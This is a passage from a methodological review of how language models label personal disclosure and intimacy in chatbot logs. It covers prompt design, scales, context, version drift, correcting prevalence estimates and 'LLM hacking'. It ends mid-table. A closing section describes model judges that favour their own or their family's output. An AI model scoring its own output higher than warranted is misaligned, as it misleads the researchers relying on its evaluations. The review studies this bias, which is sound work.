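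Other changes to the wording change the definition of self-disclosure. The prompt in *The Rise of AI Companions* excludes passing states ("I am so tired"), simple preferences ("I like pizza") and questions about the chatbot's own life. These rules keep small talk out of the count, but they also exclude "I am so tired" when it comes from someone who has hardly slept since a funeral.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares real and simulated chatbot users. GPT-5-mini kept misclassifying remarks such as "I like how detailed you are in this plan", so the team added a separate category for them. These remarks are reactions to the chatbot and reveal little about the user.

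The answer scale also affects how well models agree with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people and models rated the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with otherwise identical instructions. People and models agreed most on the 0-to-5 scale. The tasks included judging toxicity and moral choices, but not disclosure. In a pilot for the multilingual dataset discussed below, human raters also agreed more with one another about intimacy on a five-point scale (alpha = 0.38) than on a seven-point one (alpha = 0.25).

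The size of these effects depends heavily on the task. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that small choices of wording, context and model changed results by 12 to 85 percentage points. The paper is a preliminary draft about business texts, so this range is better treated as a warning than as an estimate for personal disclosures.

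### Examples and reasoning

On the security interviews, examples in the prompt raised macro-F1 by two or three points, and step-by-step reasoning raised it by three to six. Those labels had a fairly clear right answer. For labels on which people reasonably differ, the best evidence comes from *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025). They asked models to predict the share of human annotators who would apply a label, using data on hate speech, emotions in Reddit comments, and preferences between chatbot replies.

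Including five examples in the prompt brought the predictions closer to the human shares in 80% of comparisons on hate speech. Examples never did so for preferences between replies, and they usually made predictions worse for comments with ambiguous emotions. Annotators agreed on four of the five examples in each set, which may have biased the models towards predicting agreement. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that examples often failed to convey the range of human judgements on offensive language.

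Ni and colleagues found that telling ordinary chat models to think step by step improved their predictions in about 70% of comparisons. By contrast, reasoning models, which developers train on problems with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics, beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons on items that split the human annotators. Reasoning models also tended to be worse at predicting the majority label, and making them reason for longer did not clearly improve this.

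A plausible reason is that training on problems with one answer makes a model more likely to choose a single label, even for a message that two coders could fairly label differently. The reasoning models came from DeepSeek's R1 series of early 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones. The result is still a good reason to test a reasoning model on intimacy labels before assuming that more reasoning improves its judgement.

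### How much of the conversation to show

"Yes, since March" could answer "Have you been depressed?" or "Do you still have the bike?", so a model needs the earlier messages to label the reply reliably. But when it is given the whole conversation, it may give the reply a label that belongs to an earlier message.

In *Words Like Knives*, Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) tested how context affects a related judgement, whether a turn in a conversation between partners, relatives or friends could hurt the listener. GPT-4 wrote the conversations and two backstories for each, one that made a chosen character look better and one that made the same character look worse. People labelled every turn after reading the conversation and one of the backstories. The models were given the turn alone, the turn with its conversation, or the turn with its conversation and the backstory. The table gives their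 F1 scores.

| Model and backstory | Turn alone | With conversation | With backstory too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, favourable | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, unfavourable | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Llama 4, favourable | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4, unfavourable | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, favourable | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, unfavourable | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The conversation helped every time, though sometimes only slightly. The backstory helped in four cases and made results much worse in two. This is surprising because the human annotators had all read the backstory, so it should have given the models information they lacked. An unfavourable backstory made the annotators judge a character's turns more harshly, but the effect on single turns was small. Llama and Gemini may have given the backstory too much weight. The F1 scores are low partly because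 the annotators agreed only moderately, with alphas between 0.34 and 0.44.

Giving the model more conversation history doesn't always improve its labels. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025) labelled turns in students' group discussions. The model agreed better with human coders when it was given a sliding window of recent turns, each marked with its thread, than when it was given the full history.

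For disclosures, the direct evidence is that scores fell by four points when the CARE-SD team removed context selection. Other researchers have chosen a rule for using context without publishing a comparison. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the prompt tells the model to judge the target message and to use earlier ones only to work out what it means, which seems a sensible default. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of people's conversations with ChatGPT, is stricter and shows GPT-4o only the human's messages when it looks for personal data. The model therefore can't mistake the chatbot's text for a user's disclosure, but it lacks the chatbot's questions, which it would need to interpret a reply such as "Yes, since March".

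### New versions and repeated runs

Replacing a model with its successor can change what a study counts, even if the overall score barely changes. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* compared three OpenAI models for finding disclosures in chatbot queries, using 50 synthetic texts in which people had marked the disclosures. The last column is estimated from the precision and recall.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Disclosures reported for every 100 real ones |
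|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.59 | about 70 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.70 | about 90 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.71 | about 120 |

GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini have nearly the same F1, but one misses more disclosures and the other reports more that aren't there. A team that tracked disclosures over two years and switched from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini partway through would have seen the measured number rise by about 70% with no change in what users wrote. Automatic prompt optimisation raised GPT-5-mini's F1 only to 0.725, so the choice of model mattered more here than the last round of prompt tuning.

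The same model can produce different labels for the same text on repeated runs. Camuffo and colleagues recommend separating this variation from the variation caused by rewording the prompt or changing the model. Variation between repeated runs is easy to measure, but studies of disclosure often leave it out. *CARE-SD*, for example, reports one score for each condition without indicating how much it would change on a second run.

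Repeated runs show whether a model is consistent, but they are a poor guide to whether people would agree. A model may call "I still haven't told my sister I lost the job" highly intimate ten times out of ten, even though two trained coders would disagree about it. To predict which items would divide human annotators, Ni and colleagues compared running a prompt ten times and counting the answers with asking the model what share of people would apply the label. Asking for the share worked better in 95% of comparisons. For predicting the majority's label, though, counting the ten answers was usually better.

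### When small errors change a conclusion

Random errors mostly make a real difference between groups of texts harder to detect, but errors that fall mainly on one group can create a difference that isn't there. Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 messages to a companion app with 1,000 to a general assistant, and each set contains 100 deep disclosures. The model labels everything correctly except for 50 role-play messages on the companion app, which it mistakes for deep disclosures. Its accuracy is 97.5%, better than almost any figure published for this kind of task, but the researcher would report that deep disclosures are 50% more common on the companion app.

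*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong statistical conclusions across 37 annotation tasks. The team labelled data with many combinations of model and prompt, ran statistical tests on the labels, and counted the wrong conclusions. On several tasks, more than 50% of the conclusions were wrong even though the models had an F1 above 0.93. Random labels produced wrong conclusions 52.5% of the time across the tasks. The team recommends choosing the model and prompt before looking at the results, and reporting every combination tried.

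People tend to adopt a model's suggestions for subjective labels, which weakens human review as a safeguard. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found that the model's measured performance rose when the reference labels came from people who had seen its suggestions. Seeing the suggestions also made crowdworkers more confident, but no faster.

How a label is presented can also affect whether people accept it. In the interviews by Krsek and colleagues, Reddit users accepted 46% of the detector's highlights when it gave no reason, and 65% when it named a category such as "health". The two versions didn't always highlight the same words, which may explain part of the difference.

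### Invented events and other people's lives

Several kinds of error seem likely to run in one direction and so cause this kind of trouble. The clearest examples are of detectors treating something imaginary as a fact about the writer. One of Krsek and colleagues' participants had written "suppose I had an office visit with a doctor", and the detector flagged it as a real visit. That participant called this lack of awareness the tool's biggest drawback. Others found that the detector had flagged the occupations of characters in games they were playing.

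Krsek and colleagues did not count how often this happened, and their table of reasons for rejecting a highlight has no row for hypothetical or fictional statements. The detector was an older fine-tuned model that read one sentence at a time. If a post began "Imagine this" and carried on for a paragraph, the detector could not use that opening to classify the later sentences as part of the same invention. A current model that reads the whole post should do better, but how much better is an open question.

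CARE-SD tries to avoid this problem with a prompt that excludes hypothetical statements, but it doesn't report how many imaginary disclosures the model still included. The closest figure is its count of unsupported claims, which also includes invented motives and other mistakes. A useful test would take a few hundred first-person messages from chatbot logs, half of them role-play, and report the error rate for each half. Some messages would still be impossible to classify, because a person can use a character to say something true about themselves.

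A second error is to attribute someone else's secret to the writer. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found identifying details in 48% of requests for translation and 16% of requests to edit code. People paste in letters, contracts and customer lists, so many of these details probably belong to others. These figures don't measure how often a model attributes such details to the wrong person. Leaving out the chatbot's replies, as *Bowling with ChatGPT* does, doesn't remove pasted text.

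Whether this counts as an error depends on the purpose. Some of Krsek and colleagues' participants wanted a warning when they wrote about a spouse's addiction, in case the spouse recognised the story. For a privacy tool, that disclosure matters even though it isn't about the writer. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* uses one prompt to find queries in which users disclose something about themselves, and a slightly different one to find details about anybody when it estimates privacy risk. The two kinds of disclosure can also overlap. "My brother is back in prison" is about the brother, but it also reveals that the writer has a brother in prison, so a codebook needs to state which of the two facts to label.

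### Topic, emotion and length

Someone who writes "I teach a course on depression" has mentioned a sensitive topic but disclosed little more than a job. A model that relies on topic would rate this sentence too highly. Still, relying on topic often works. In Pei and Jurgens's study of questions, topics alone predicted human intimacy scores with a correlation of 0.62.

The clearest measurement of this mistake concerns a different label, cultural dependence. For *MuBench* (2025), a set of multilingual tests, researchers asked GPT-4o to flag questions whose correct answer clearly depends on the reader's culture. It flagged 1,193 of 2,452 questions in Indonesian, but human experts agreed with only about 2% of those flags. GPT-4o tended to flag anything about religion or a particular region, despite the narrower instruction.

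It is reasonable to suspect that topic biases models' ratings of personal disclosures, but the evidence is only suggestive. In the privacy survey, most models rated posts about mental health as more private than people did, but those posts contained painful details as well as a sensitive topic. To separate the two, researchers could write pairs of messages on the same topic, one shallow and one deep, and test whether models distinguish them as well as people do.

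Emotional wording can also be a misleading cue. "I'm DEVASTATED they cancelled my show!!!" discloses less than the plainly worded "The scan came back. It's in the liver." *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) used GPT-5 to rate how subjective texts were from 0 to 100. Apparently to guard against the same cue, the prompt told the model that a subjective text needn't be emotional and that it shouldn't lower the score for lack of emotion. The paper doesn't compare scores with and without this instruction, so its effect is unknown.

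The direction of such a bias is also unclear. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier work in which models leaned towards negative emotions, which would make ordinary complaints look like distress. Shen and colleagues found that models consistently overestimated how good a message would make the listener feel. Neither tendency translates directly into a rating of depth.

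Length can inflate scores without any misunderstanding by the model. Many schemes call a message deep if any part of it is. Suppose a model wrongly marks 5% of ordinary sentences as deep, and that these errors are independent. It will then wrongly mark about 10% of two-sentence messages and 64% of 20-sentence messages:

1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10 and 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The last step of CARE-SD works this way, assigning a category to an answer if any of its windows had that category. This keeps a disclosure that appears in only one window from being lost, but longer answers have more windows and so more chances of a false alarm.

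A good way to test whether length biases a model's ratings would be to add a few neutral sentences to a message and see whether its rating changes. None of the disclosure studies above reports such a test. A correlation between length and rated depth would be weaker evidence and wouldn't prove bias, because people who have something painful to tell often need more words. Short texts can also be intimate. The three-word tweet "need a kiss" averaged 4.75 out of 5 in the multilingual dataset described next.

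### Languages, dialects and cultures

Language is the only item on this list that researchers have measured for intimacy itself, though with older models. Pei, Silva and colleagues (2022) organised a competition, *SemEval 2023 Task 9*, in which teams trained models to predict the intimacy of tweets. The dataset has 13,372 tweets in ten languages. Seven native speakers of the tweet's language rated each one from 1 ("not intimate at all") to 5 ("very intimate").

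Teams could train on English, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, French and Chinese. The organisers kept Arabic, Dutch, Korean and Hindi for testing only. Their strongest baseline overall was XLM-T, a multilingual model trained on 200 million tweets. Its correlation with the human ratings was between 0.65 and 0.73 in the six training languages, but 0.64 in Arabic, 0.59 in Dutch, 0.35 in Korean and 0.24 in Hindi. So a model could match human ratings well in one language and poorly in another, even though its pretraining included both.

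The human labels may explain part of the weak result for Hindi. The organisers removed 26 Hindi raters for failing attention checks, compared with no more than two in most languages. For the four test-only languages, they also dropped tweets on which the ratings varied widely, including 40% of the Hindi tweets, which makes the remaining labels look more consistent. The alpha for Hindi is 0.61, the highest of the ten languages, but it isn't comparable with the 0.48 for English because the organisers kept the English tweets on which raters disagreed.

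In the same project, the kind of text had a large effect on performance. Before collecting ratings, the organisers trained XLM-T on Pei and Jurgens's Reddit questions, and it reached a correlation of 0.80 on English questions but 0.43 on a random sample of tweets. The correlation fell more between questions and tweets than it did between most of the languages.

Entrants tried to compensate for the missing languages in different ways. Dadas (2023), in *OPI at SemEval 2023 Task 9*, trained a model on a large collection of multilingual tweets and then used its own predictions as extra training examples. He names language structure, cultural norms and the expression of emotion as the main difficulties. Chavan and Patwardhan (2023), in *Text Intimacy Analysis using Ensembles of Multilingual Transformers*, got their best results by combining several multilingual models with one specific to each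 language.

All of these are small trained models, and current prompted models know far more Korean and Hindi. On the Estonian texts, GPT-5's subjectivity scores were reasonably close to people's, differing by 1 to 18 points out of 100. When the team asked for explanations without specifying a language, GPT-5 wrote some in English and some in Estonian. This is harmless in itself, but it shows that the languages of the prompt and the text both affect the output. Intimacy ratings may not transfer as well, because speakers of different languages show closeness in different ways. Korean, for instance, marks it in verb endings that have no English equivalent.

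Cultural differences are harder to measure than differences in language skill. If Spanish tweets get higher ratings than Korean ones, the Spanish tweets may be more intimate or the Spanish raters may use the scale more freely. In the privacy survey, readers from Africa, Europe and North America gave the same texts the same average rating, but they all read English, and an average can hide disagreement about particular topics. To show that a model applies one culture's norms to another, a study would need to have people from both cultures rate the same texts and compare the model's ratings with each group's.

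When a text is in dialect, a model may treat its unfamiliar or informal wording as a sign of closeness. Human raters could make the same mistake. In the tweet dataset, a slangy complaint about embarrassing fingernails averaged 4.67, well above "Love you" at 4.00. The raters may have responded to the embarrassment or to the slang, and a model trained on their scores would learn to do the same.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) tests whether models can classify features of the dialect in 100 stretches of conversation and continue those conversations convincingly. A model could do both well and still rate a confession as more intimate because of the dialect it is written in. Researchers could check this fairly easily by having speakers of the dialect write the same confession in the dialect and in standard English, then comparing the model's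 ratings.

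## Model-made labels in studies of chatbot conversations

Most researchers who label disclosures use the labels to answer another question, such as how often people confide in chatbots or whether one chatbot draws out more disclosure than another. Mistakes in the labels carry over into the answer. This applies to the GPT-4.1 labels for Replika conversations mentioned earlier and to several larger studies of what people tell chatbots.

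### From label errors to a wrong percentage

Suppose 500 of 10,000 messages, or 5%, are deep disclosures. A model with a sensitivity (also called recall) of 90% flags 90% of them, or 450. Its specificity is 95%, so it correctly leaves 95% of the other 9,500 messages unflagged and wrongly flags the remaining 475. The researcher counts 925 flagged messages and reports that 9.25% of all messages are deep disclosures, nearly twice the true figure.

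In general, if π is the true share and q is the share that the model flags:

q = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for π recovers the true share:

π = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05

Epidemiologists use this formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct for imperfect medical tests. Its accuracy depends on the error rates used, and for something rare the specificity matters most. A reported 9.25% would imply that only 2.7% of messages are deep if the true specificity were 93%, or 7.2% if it were 97%. A ten-point error in sensitivity changes the estimate less, since a sensitivity of 80% would imply 5.7%. To measure a specificity of about 95% to within two points, a team needs around 450 messages that a coder has judged not to be deep.

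In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah and colleagues used a zero-shot prompt to have GPT-4 label the sensitive topics in 5,000 English conversations from WildChat. The topics included health, money, sex, personal relationships and job applications, and almost 15% of conversations mentioned at least one. The researchers checked only conversations that GPT-4 had flagged. They read 20 for each topic and found that 87% of the labels were correct on average. They dropped one topic, quoted emails and messages, because its accuracy was below 70%.

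This check measures precision but not how many sensitive conversations GPT-4 missed. The true share equals the reported share times precision, divided by recall, so the 15% would become roughly 13% if GPT-4 missed nothing and 26% if it missed half. Twenty conversations are also too few to estimate precision well for a single topic. If 17 of the 20 are correct, the true precision could be between about 62% and 97%.

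Sampling also affected which task was most common. In the main sample, which included one conversation per internet address, it was asking for an explanation. Without that limit, it was writing stories, because a few heavy users had asked for a great many. A reported percentage therefore needs to specify whether it is a share of conversations or, as in the limited sample, approximately a share of people.

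Many of the flagged conversations weren't self-disclosures. The example for politics and religion is a question about how to stop North Korea's leader, which reveals very little about the person asking. GPT-4 is an old model and its labels are mainly of historical interest, but researchers using a newer model would still need to check the conversations it left unflagged.

### A validation sample that contradicts the headline

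Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, in *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), checked for both kinds of error. They collected 102,627 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had made public through sharing links, and successfully analysed 100,342. They removed the chatbots' replies so that an address invented by a chatbot wouldn't count as a disclosure.

A program first used fixed patterns to find structured details, such as email addresses and social security numbers, and replaced each with a coded placeholder. Then gpt-oss:20b, an open model with 20 billion parameters, processed the text on the team's own computer. Its prompt contained 44 codes in 12 categories and instructions to score sensitivity, identifiability and exposure from 1 to 4. The exposure score distinguishes typing in a social security number from asking about its format.

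The model flagged 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. The team calls this a lower bound on private disclosure to chatbots, because people presumably share only the conversations they consider suitable.

Three privacy experts then read 200 conversations, and the team compared the model's labels with the majority view:

| | Model: private data | Model: none |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts: private data** | 69 | 31 |
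| **Experts: none** | 14 | 86 |

The sensitivity here is 69% and the specificity is 86%. These figures can't apply to the full collection, because a model that wrongly flags 14% of harmless conversations would flag at least 14% of all conversations, and this one flagged 8.1%. The correction formula gives an impossible answer:

π = (0.081 + 0.86 − 1) / (0.69 + 0.86 − 1) = −0.059 / 0.55 = −0.11

The likely reason is how the team chose the 200 conversations. It describes them as a stratified random sample of conversations "with and without privacy issues", and before the experts had read them, the model's own labels were the obvious way to tell the two apart. If the team did sample at random from the flagged and unflagged conversations, sensitivity and specificity in the sample would be misleading, but the experts' verdicts within each group would still apply to the full collection. The experts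 agreed with 69 of the 83 flags (83%) and found private data in 31 of the 117 unflagged conversations (26%). The estimate for the whole collection would then be:

0.081 × 0.83 + 0.919 × 0.26 ≈ 0.31

On that reading, about 31% of the conversations contain private data, nearly four times the published figure of 8.1%. The margin of error is about seven or eight points, and the estimate depends on a guess about the sampling. But the published table doesn't support 8.1% under either reading. The unflagged conversations influence the estimate most because there are so many of them, so checking only flagged items can be very misleading.

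The errors also affect which kind of disclosure looks most common. In the full collection, location was the largest category with 3,485 findings, followed by profile details such as names, jobs and family, with 2,217. In the validation sample, the model found location data 24 times, while the experts found it about 12 times on average. It found profile details 40 times, compared with the experts' 68. The model tended to flag any mention of a city and to miss jobs and employers. If its error rates were the same in the full collection, the corrected counts would be about 1,700 for location and 3,800 for profile details, which would make profile details the larger category.

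The team reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80 for agreement among the experts, but two of them had settled all their disagreements before the team calculated it. The third expert could therefore never change the majority view, so the reference labels are the joint judgement of the other two. The third expert disagreed with them on 30 of the 200 conversations, which is 15%, not the 10% the team reports. The model's disagreement rate was 22.5%, which is closer to an independent expert's rate than the paper suggests, though the model's errors tended to go in particular directions.

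### Long conversations and "at least one" labels

Mollaeefar and colleagues also report that longer conversations carry more privacy risk. The pipeline split any conversation of more than 20,000 characters into chunks of about 15,000, and the model read each chunk separately. A conversation counted as private if the model found private data in any chunk. The pipeline flagged 20% of the 2,036 conversations it split, about two and a half times the overall rate.

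As the previous section explained, longer conversations have more chances to be flagged, rightly or wrongly. If the model flagged each chunk with the same 8% probability, wherever it came from, it would flag 22% of conversations with three chunks, 39% of those with six and 63% of those with twelve. The published rates are often above 30% beyond six chunks and often approach or exceed 50% beyond twelve. The rise with length is therefore not evidence that people become less careful as they go on. A rate per thousand words would be a better test.

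The result about timing is harder to explain by errors in the labels. Of the 1,182 findings in long conversations, 60% came from the last quarter of the user's turns, and errors spread evenly over the text wouldn't produce such a peak. But the quarters are measured in turns, not words, so one long document pasted near the end could add many findings to the last quarter. The statistical test also treats the findings as independent, although they come from only 407 conversations. The team suggests that users may gradually lose awareness of privacy, but acknowledges that they may instead give background early and specific details later. The labels can't distinguish between these explanations.

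False alarms can also inflate the share of people counted as having done something at least once. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, report that 92.9% of the people who donated their chats had at least one companionship conversation. (The paper is a later version of *The Rise of AI Companions*, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in 2026.) Donors gave about 20 sessions each on average, so, as with the 20-sentence messages above, a 5% rate of false alarms could by itself produce a figure of about 64%. Error probably doesn't explain most of the 92.9%, because emotional or social support came up in 80% of the donated sessions.

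### Which findings depend on the disclosure labels?

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Of these, 237 donated their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages. Llama 3-70B sorted the messages into high, low and no self-disclosure, following the definitions described earlier.

The best-known result is that using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, more strongly among people who disclosed more. This result doesn't depend on Llama's labels, because the study measured disclosure with seven survey questions about how comfortable people felt sharing personal thoughts, feelings and experiences with chatbots. People may misjudge their own behaviour, though. The team could also test the interaction with disclosure for only two measures of companionship, and it appeared for just one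 of them, which was based on people's stated main reason for using chatbots.

After Llama had sorted the messages by level, the team used GPT-4o to find the main topics at each level. Topics at the high level included emotional distress (60.8%), suicidal thoughts (18.0%) and substance use (17.5%). Topics at the low level included more abstract ones, such as philosophical perspectives (26.2%).

Part of this contrast is true by definition, because emotionally vulnerable content, such as messages about distress, was itself a reason for a high label. The percentages show which kinds of sensitive content are common, but they can't show that people who disclose a lot tend to be distressed. The 18.0% is a share of the material labelled high, some of which may be role-play, so it doesn't mean that 18% of users had suicidal thoughts.

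In the human check, Llama agreed with three annotators 92% of the time on average, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. That is excellent for a three-level label, but if few messages were at the high level, Llama could have mislabeled many of them without lowering overall agreement much. Precision and recall for the high level alone would show whether it did.

The well-being analysis uses a different set of model-made labels. Llama summarised each donated session, and GPT-4o sorted the summaries by type of use. People with a larger share of companionship sessions reported lower well-being. On average, three annotators agreed with 97% of the summaries and 93% of the classifications. However, one summary classified as emotional and social support describes a user who wants the strength to carry on a legacy and play a role in an ongoing conflict, which sounds more like a character in a story. If people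 with lower well-being do more role-play like this, such errors could affect the association between companionship use and well-being.

### Errors that differ between groups

When a model has the same error rates in every group, real differences between groups usually look smaller. Suppose 5% of messages to one app and 10% of messages to another are deep disclosures. If the model correctly labels 90% of the deep messages and 95% of the others in both apps, it will label 9.25% and 13.5% of messages as deep. The second app's true rate is twice the first's, but its measured rate is only about one and a half times as high.

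Errors that differ can hide the difference completely:

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of deep disclosures | 5% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 97.5% |
| Reported share | 9.25% | 9.25% |

This could happen if people on app B wrote more plainly. A model that relies on emotional wording would miss more of their disclosures and also wrongly flag fewer of their other messages. The researcher would wrongly conclude that people confide equally in both apps, and a larger sample would increase the researcher's confidence in that conclusion.

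Random assignment doesn't remove this risk when the treatment changes how people write. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a trial at Google DeepMind, reported in *Tailored to you*, in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group, the chatbot received summaries of each person's earlier conversations. In another, it had a profile based on a survey the person had filled in before the study. In the control group, it was given no information about the person.

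Each day, participants rated how intimate or deep the conversation had been, and these ratings rose at about the same rate in all three groups. The team also used an automatic method to count disclosures in the participants' messages, counting opinions, experiences, feelings and facts separately. These counts rose faster in the group whose chatbot remembered (about 0.25 a day) than in the control group (about 0.16). Averaged over the study, the counts were 3.34 for the memory group and 3.04 for the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.052). The team presents these exploratory analyses cautiously.

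Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have shared more with the chatbot that remembered without feeling that the conversation was more intimate. The two measures needn't conflict, because someone who mentions three more facts about a sister's wedding raises the count without making the conversation any deeper.

A modest difference in labelling errors could also produce the gap. If people in both groups made 3.8 disclosures, and the method caught 80% of them in the control group and 88% in the memory group, the counts would be 3.04 and 3.34. A chatbot's memory could plausibly change the error rate in either direction. If the chatbot asks about the sister by name, people may answer in full sentences that are easy to detect, which would inflate the measured effect. If people write "same as yesterday, really" because the chatbot already knows the story, the method may miss the disclosure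 and understate the effect. Coders who didn't know which chatbot each person had used could settle this by labelling a random sample from each group.

### Correcting the estimate with a random human sample

A random human-labelled sample can also correct the result without a separate estimate of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a model labels 100,000 messages and flags 9.25% as deep. A trained coder labels a random 2,000 of them and marks 4.8% as deep, while the model flags 9.05% of the same 2,000. The model's figure for the sample is 4.25 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 is 9.25 − 4.25 = 5.0%.

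This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a method for combining many model predictions with a few trusted labels. A more general version is:

estimate = coder's rate in the sample + λ × (model's rate overall − model's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives 4.8 + (9.25 − 9.05) = 5.0%. The model flagged a slightly smaller share of messages in this sample than in the full set, so its labels help by letting the estimate adjust for the difference. Setting λ to 0 ignores the model and leaves the coder's 4.8%.

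With the error rates used above, the simple version with λ = 1 is slightly less precise for rare disclosures than the coder's labels alone, because the model's false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. Precision is highest when λ is about 0.48, which gives an estimate of 4.9%. The margin of error is then about 0.7 points, compared with nearly 1.0 for the coder's labels alone. Reaching that margin with human labels alone would take about 3,400 of them instead of 2,000. This is a useful saving, but the estimate is still far less precise than one from 100,000 correct labels.

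Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea to each message, which makes it convenient for regressions and comparisons between groups. A message that no coder has read keeps the model's label. A message in the human sample gets a corrected value:

corrected value = model's label + (coder's label − model's label) / probability of selection

If coders check 2,000 of 100,000 messages, the probability of selection is 0.02. If the model labels a message as deep (1) and the coder doesn't (0), its corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.02 = −49. This value makes no sense as a label for one message, but the correction is so large because the error represents about 50 similar errors among the unchecked messages. The average of the corrected values over the whole dataset is an unbiased estimate. A researcher can then use the corrected values as the outcome in a regression on variables such as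 the user's age or the type of chatbot.

The method remains valid when the model makes different errors in different groups, because the human-coded sample includes those errors in the right proportions. The selection probabilities can differ, but they must all be known and above zero. A team could therefore have its coder read one in five flagged messages and one in a hundred unflagged ones, which makes sense when deep disclosures are rare. The 20 conversations per topic in *Trust No Bot* can't support such a correction, because unflagged conversations had no chance of selection. The 200 in *Chatbot Confessions* could support one if its team stated how it drew them.

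Both methods correct the model's labels towards those of the coder who labelled the sample, so the results depend on what that coder counts as deep. The two CALICO coders agreed on only about a third of intimacy labels, so correcting towards coder A and towards coder B could give quite different percentages, each with a narrow margin of error. A team can report both percentages or have its coders settle their differences first, but labelling more messages won't remove the disagreement.

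### Choosing the model that gives the result

A researcher usually tries several models and prompts before choosing one combination. Three models and five prompts produce 15 sets of labels, and so 15 possible results. If the results were independent and there were no real effect, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test would be 54%. In practice the results are correlated, which lowers that chance, but labeling errors that differ between groups can raise it.

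Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking". Their 2025 study, *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested more than 2,000 hypotheses with labels from 18 models and treated the conclusions from human labels as correct. The strongest models led to a wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three, and small models for about half. Mistakes included finding effects that didn't exist, missing real ones and getting their direction wrong. Mistakes were less common for large effects, so a result that only just reaches significance deserves the most suspicion.

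This can happen to an honest researcher. Someone who expects people to confide more in a companion app may try two prompts, find the difference with only one of them, and decide that the other was badly worded. Deliberate manipulation is also easy. Baumann and colleagues found that a few models and reworded prompts were enough to make almost anything look statistically significant.

They also found that statistical corrections like those described above were of limited help, because they reduced the number of false effects but missed more real ones. The example with 2,000 human labels shows why. Comparing two apps with 2,000 labels each would leave a margin of error of about one percentage point on the difference. If the true difference is half a point, an uncorrected analysis of 100,000 messages may report a precise but wrong answer, while the corrected analysis will probably find no clear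 difference.

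## Judges from the same model family as the chatbot

Labelling errors are most harmful when they differ between the groups being compared. Researchers have an obvious reason to expect such errors when they compare two chatbots using scores from a model related to one of them. A judge is a model whose scores researchers use to evaluate, select or train another model. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output higher than the quality warrants. Family bias is its tendency to overrate output from other models of the same developer or lineage.

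### Whose words the judge reads

Suppose a team wants to know which of two chatbots has more intimate conversations, and it uses a judge from the same model family as one of them. The possible errors depend on who wrote the text that the judge scores.

| Text that the judge scores | Invented example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's words | "Thank you for trusting me with this." | Self-preference or family bias |
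| A real user's words | "I still haven't told my sister I lost the job." | A mistaken idea of intimacy that judge and chatbot share |
| A simulated user's words | The same sentence, written by a model playing a user | Both |

Self-preference applies directly when the judge scores the chatbot's replies, because the judge or a closely related model wrote them. For example, a team might score how warm the replies are or how much the chatbot reveals about an invented life.

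This also applies to simulated users, though it is easier to overlook. Researchers often prompt a model to play a person with a secret, because volunteers are slow to recruit and may find the topic painful. If the simulated user comes from the judge's family, its text may match what the judge rates as deep disclosure better than anything a real person would type. In the CAPID benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did better on stories it had helped write than on real Reddit queries, but so did the fine-tuned Llama model, so this is only weak evidence of a family effect.

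A judge from the same model family as the chatbot may make the same mistakes about intimacy as the chatbot does. This can happen even when the messages come from real users and the judge therefore can't favour its own output. If both models treated any mention of therapy as a deep disclosure, the judge would overrate such messages whichever chatbot the person was using. But the related chatbot would also encourage users to say more about therapy, so its users would write more of the messages that the judge overrates. Researchers comparing the chatbots would then conclude that this one is better at getting people to open up.

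*Bowling with ChatGPT* hid the chatbot's replies from the judge, which prevents a reply such as "Thank you for trusting me with this" from influencing the label. Hiding the replies doesn't remove the chatbot's influence on what the person wrote.

### When a higher score is partly earned

When a judge gives higher scores to chatbots from its own model family, those scores may be accurate. Suppose trained coders and a judge from chatbot A's family rate how intimate the replies of chatbots A and B are, from 1 to 5.

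| | Coders' average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A (same family as the judge) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
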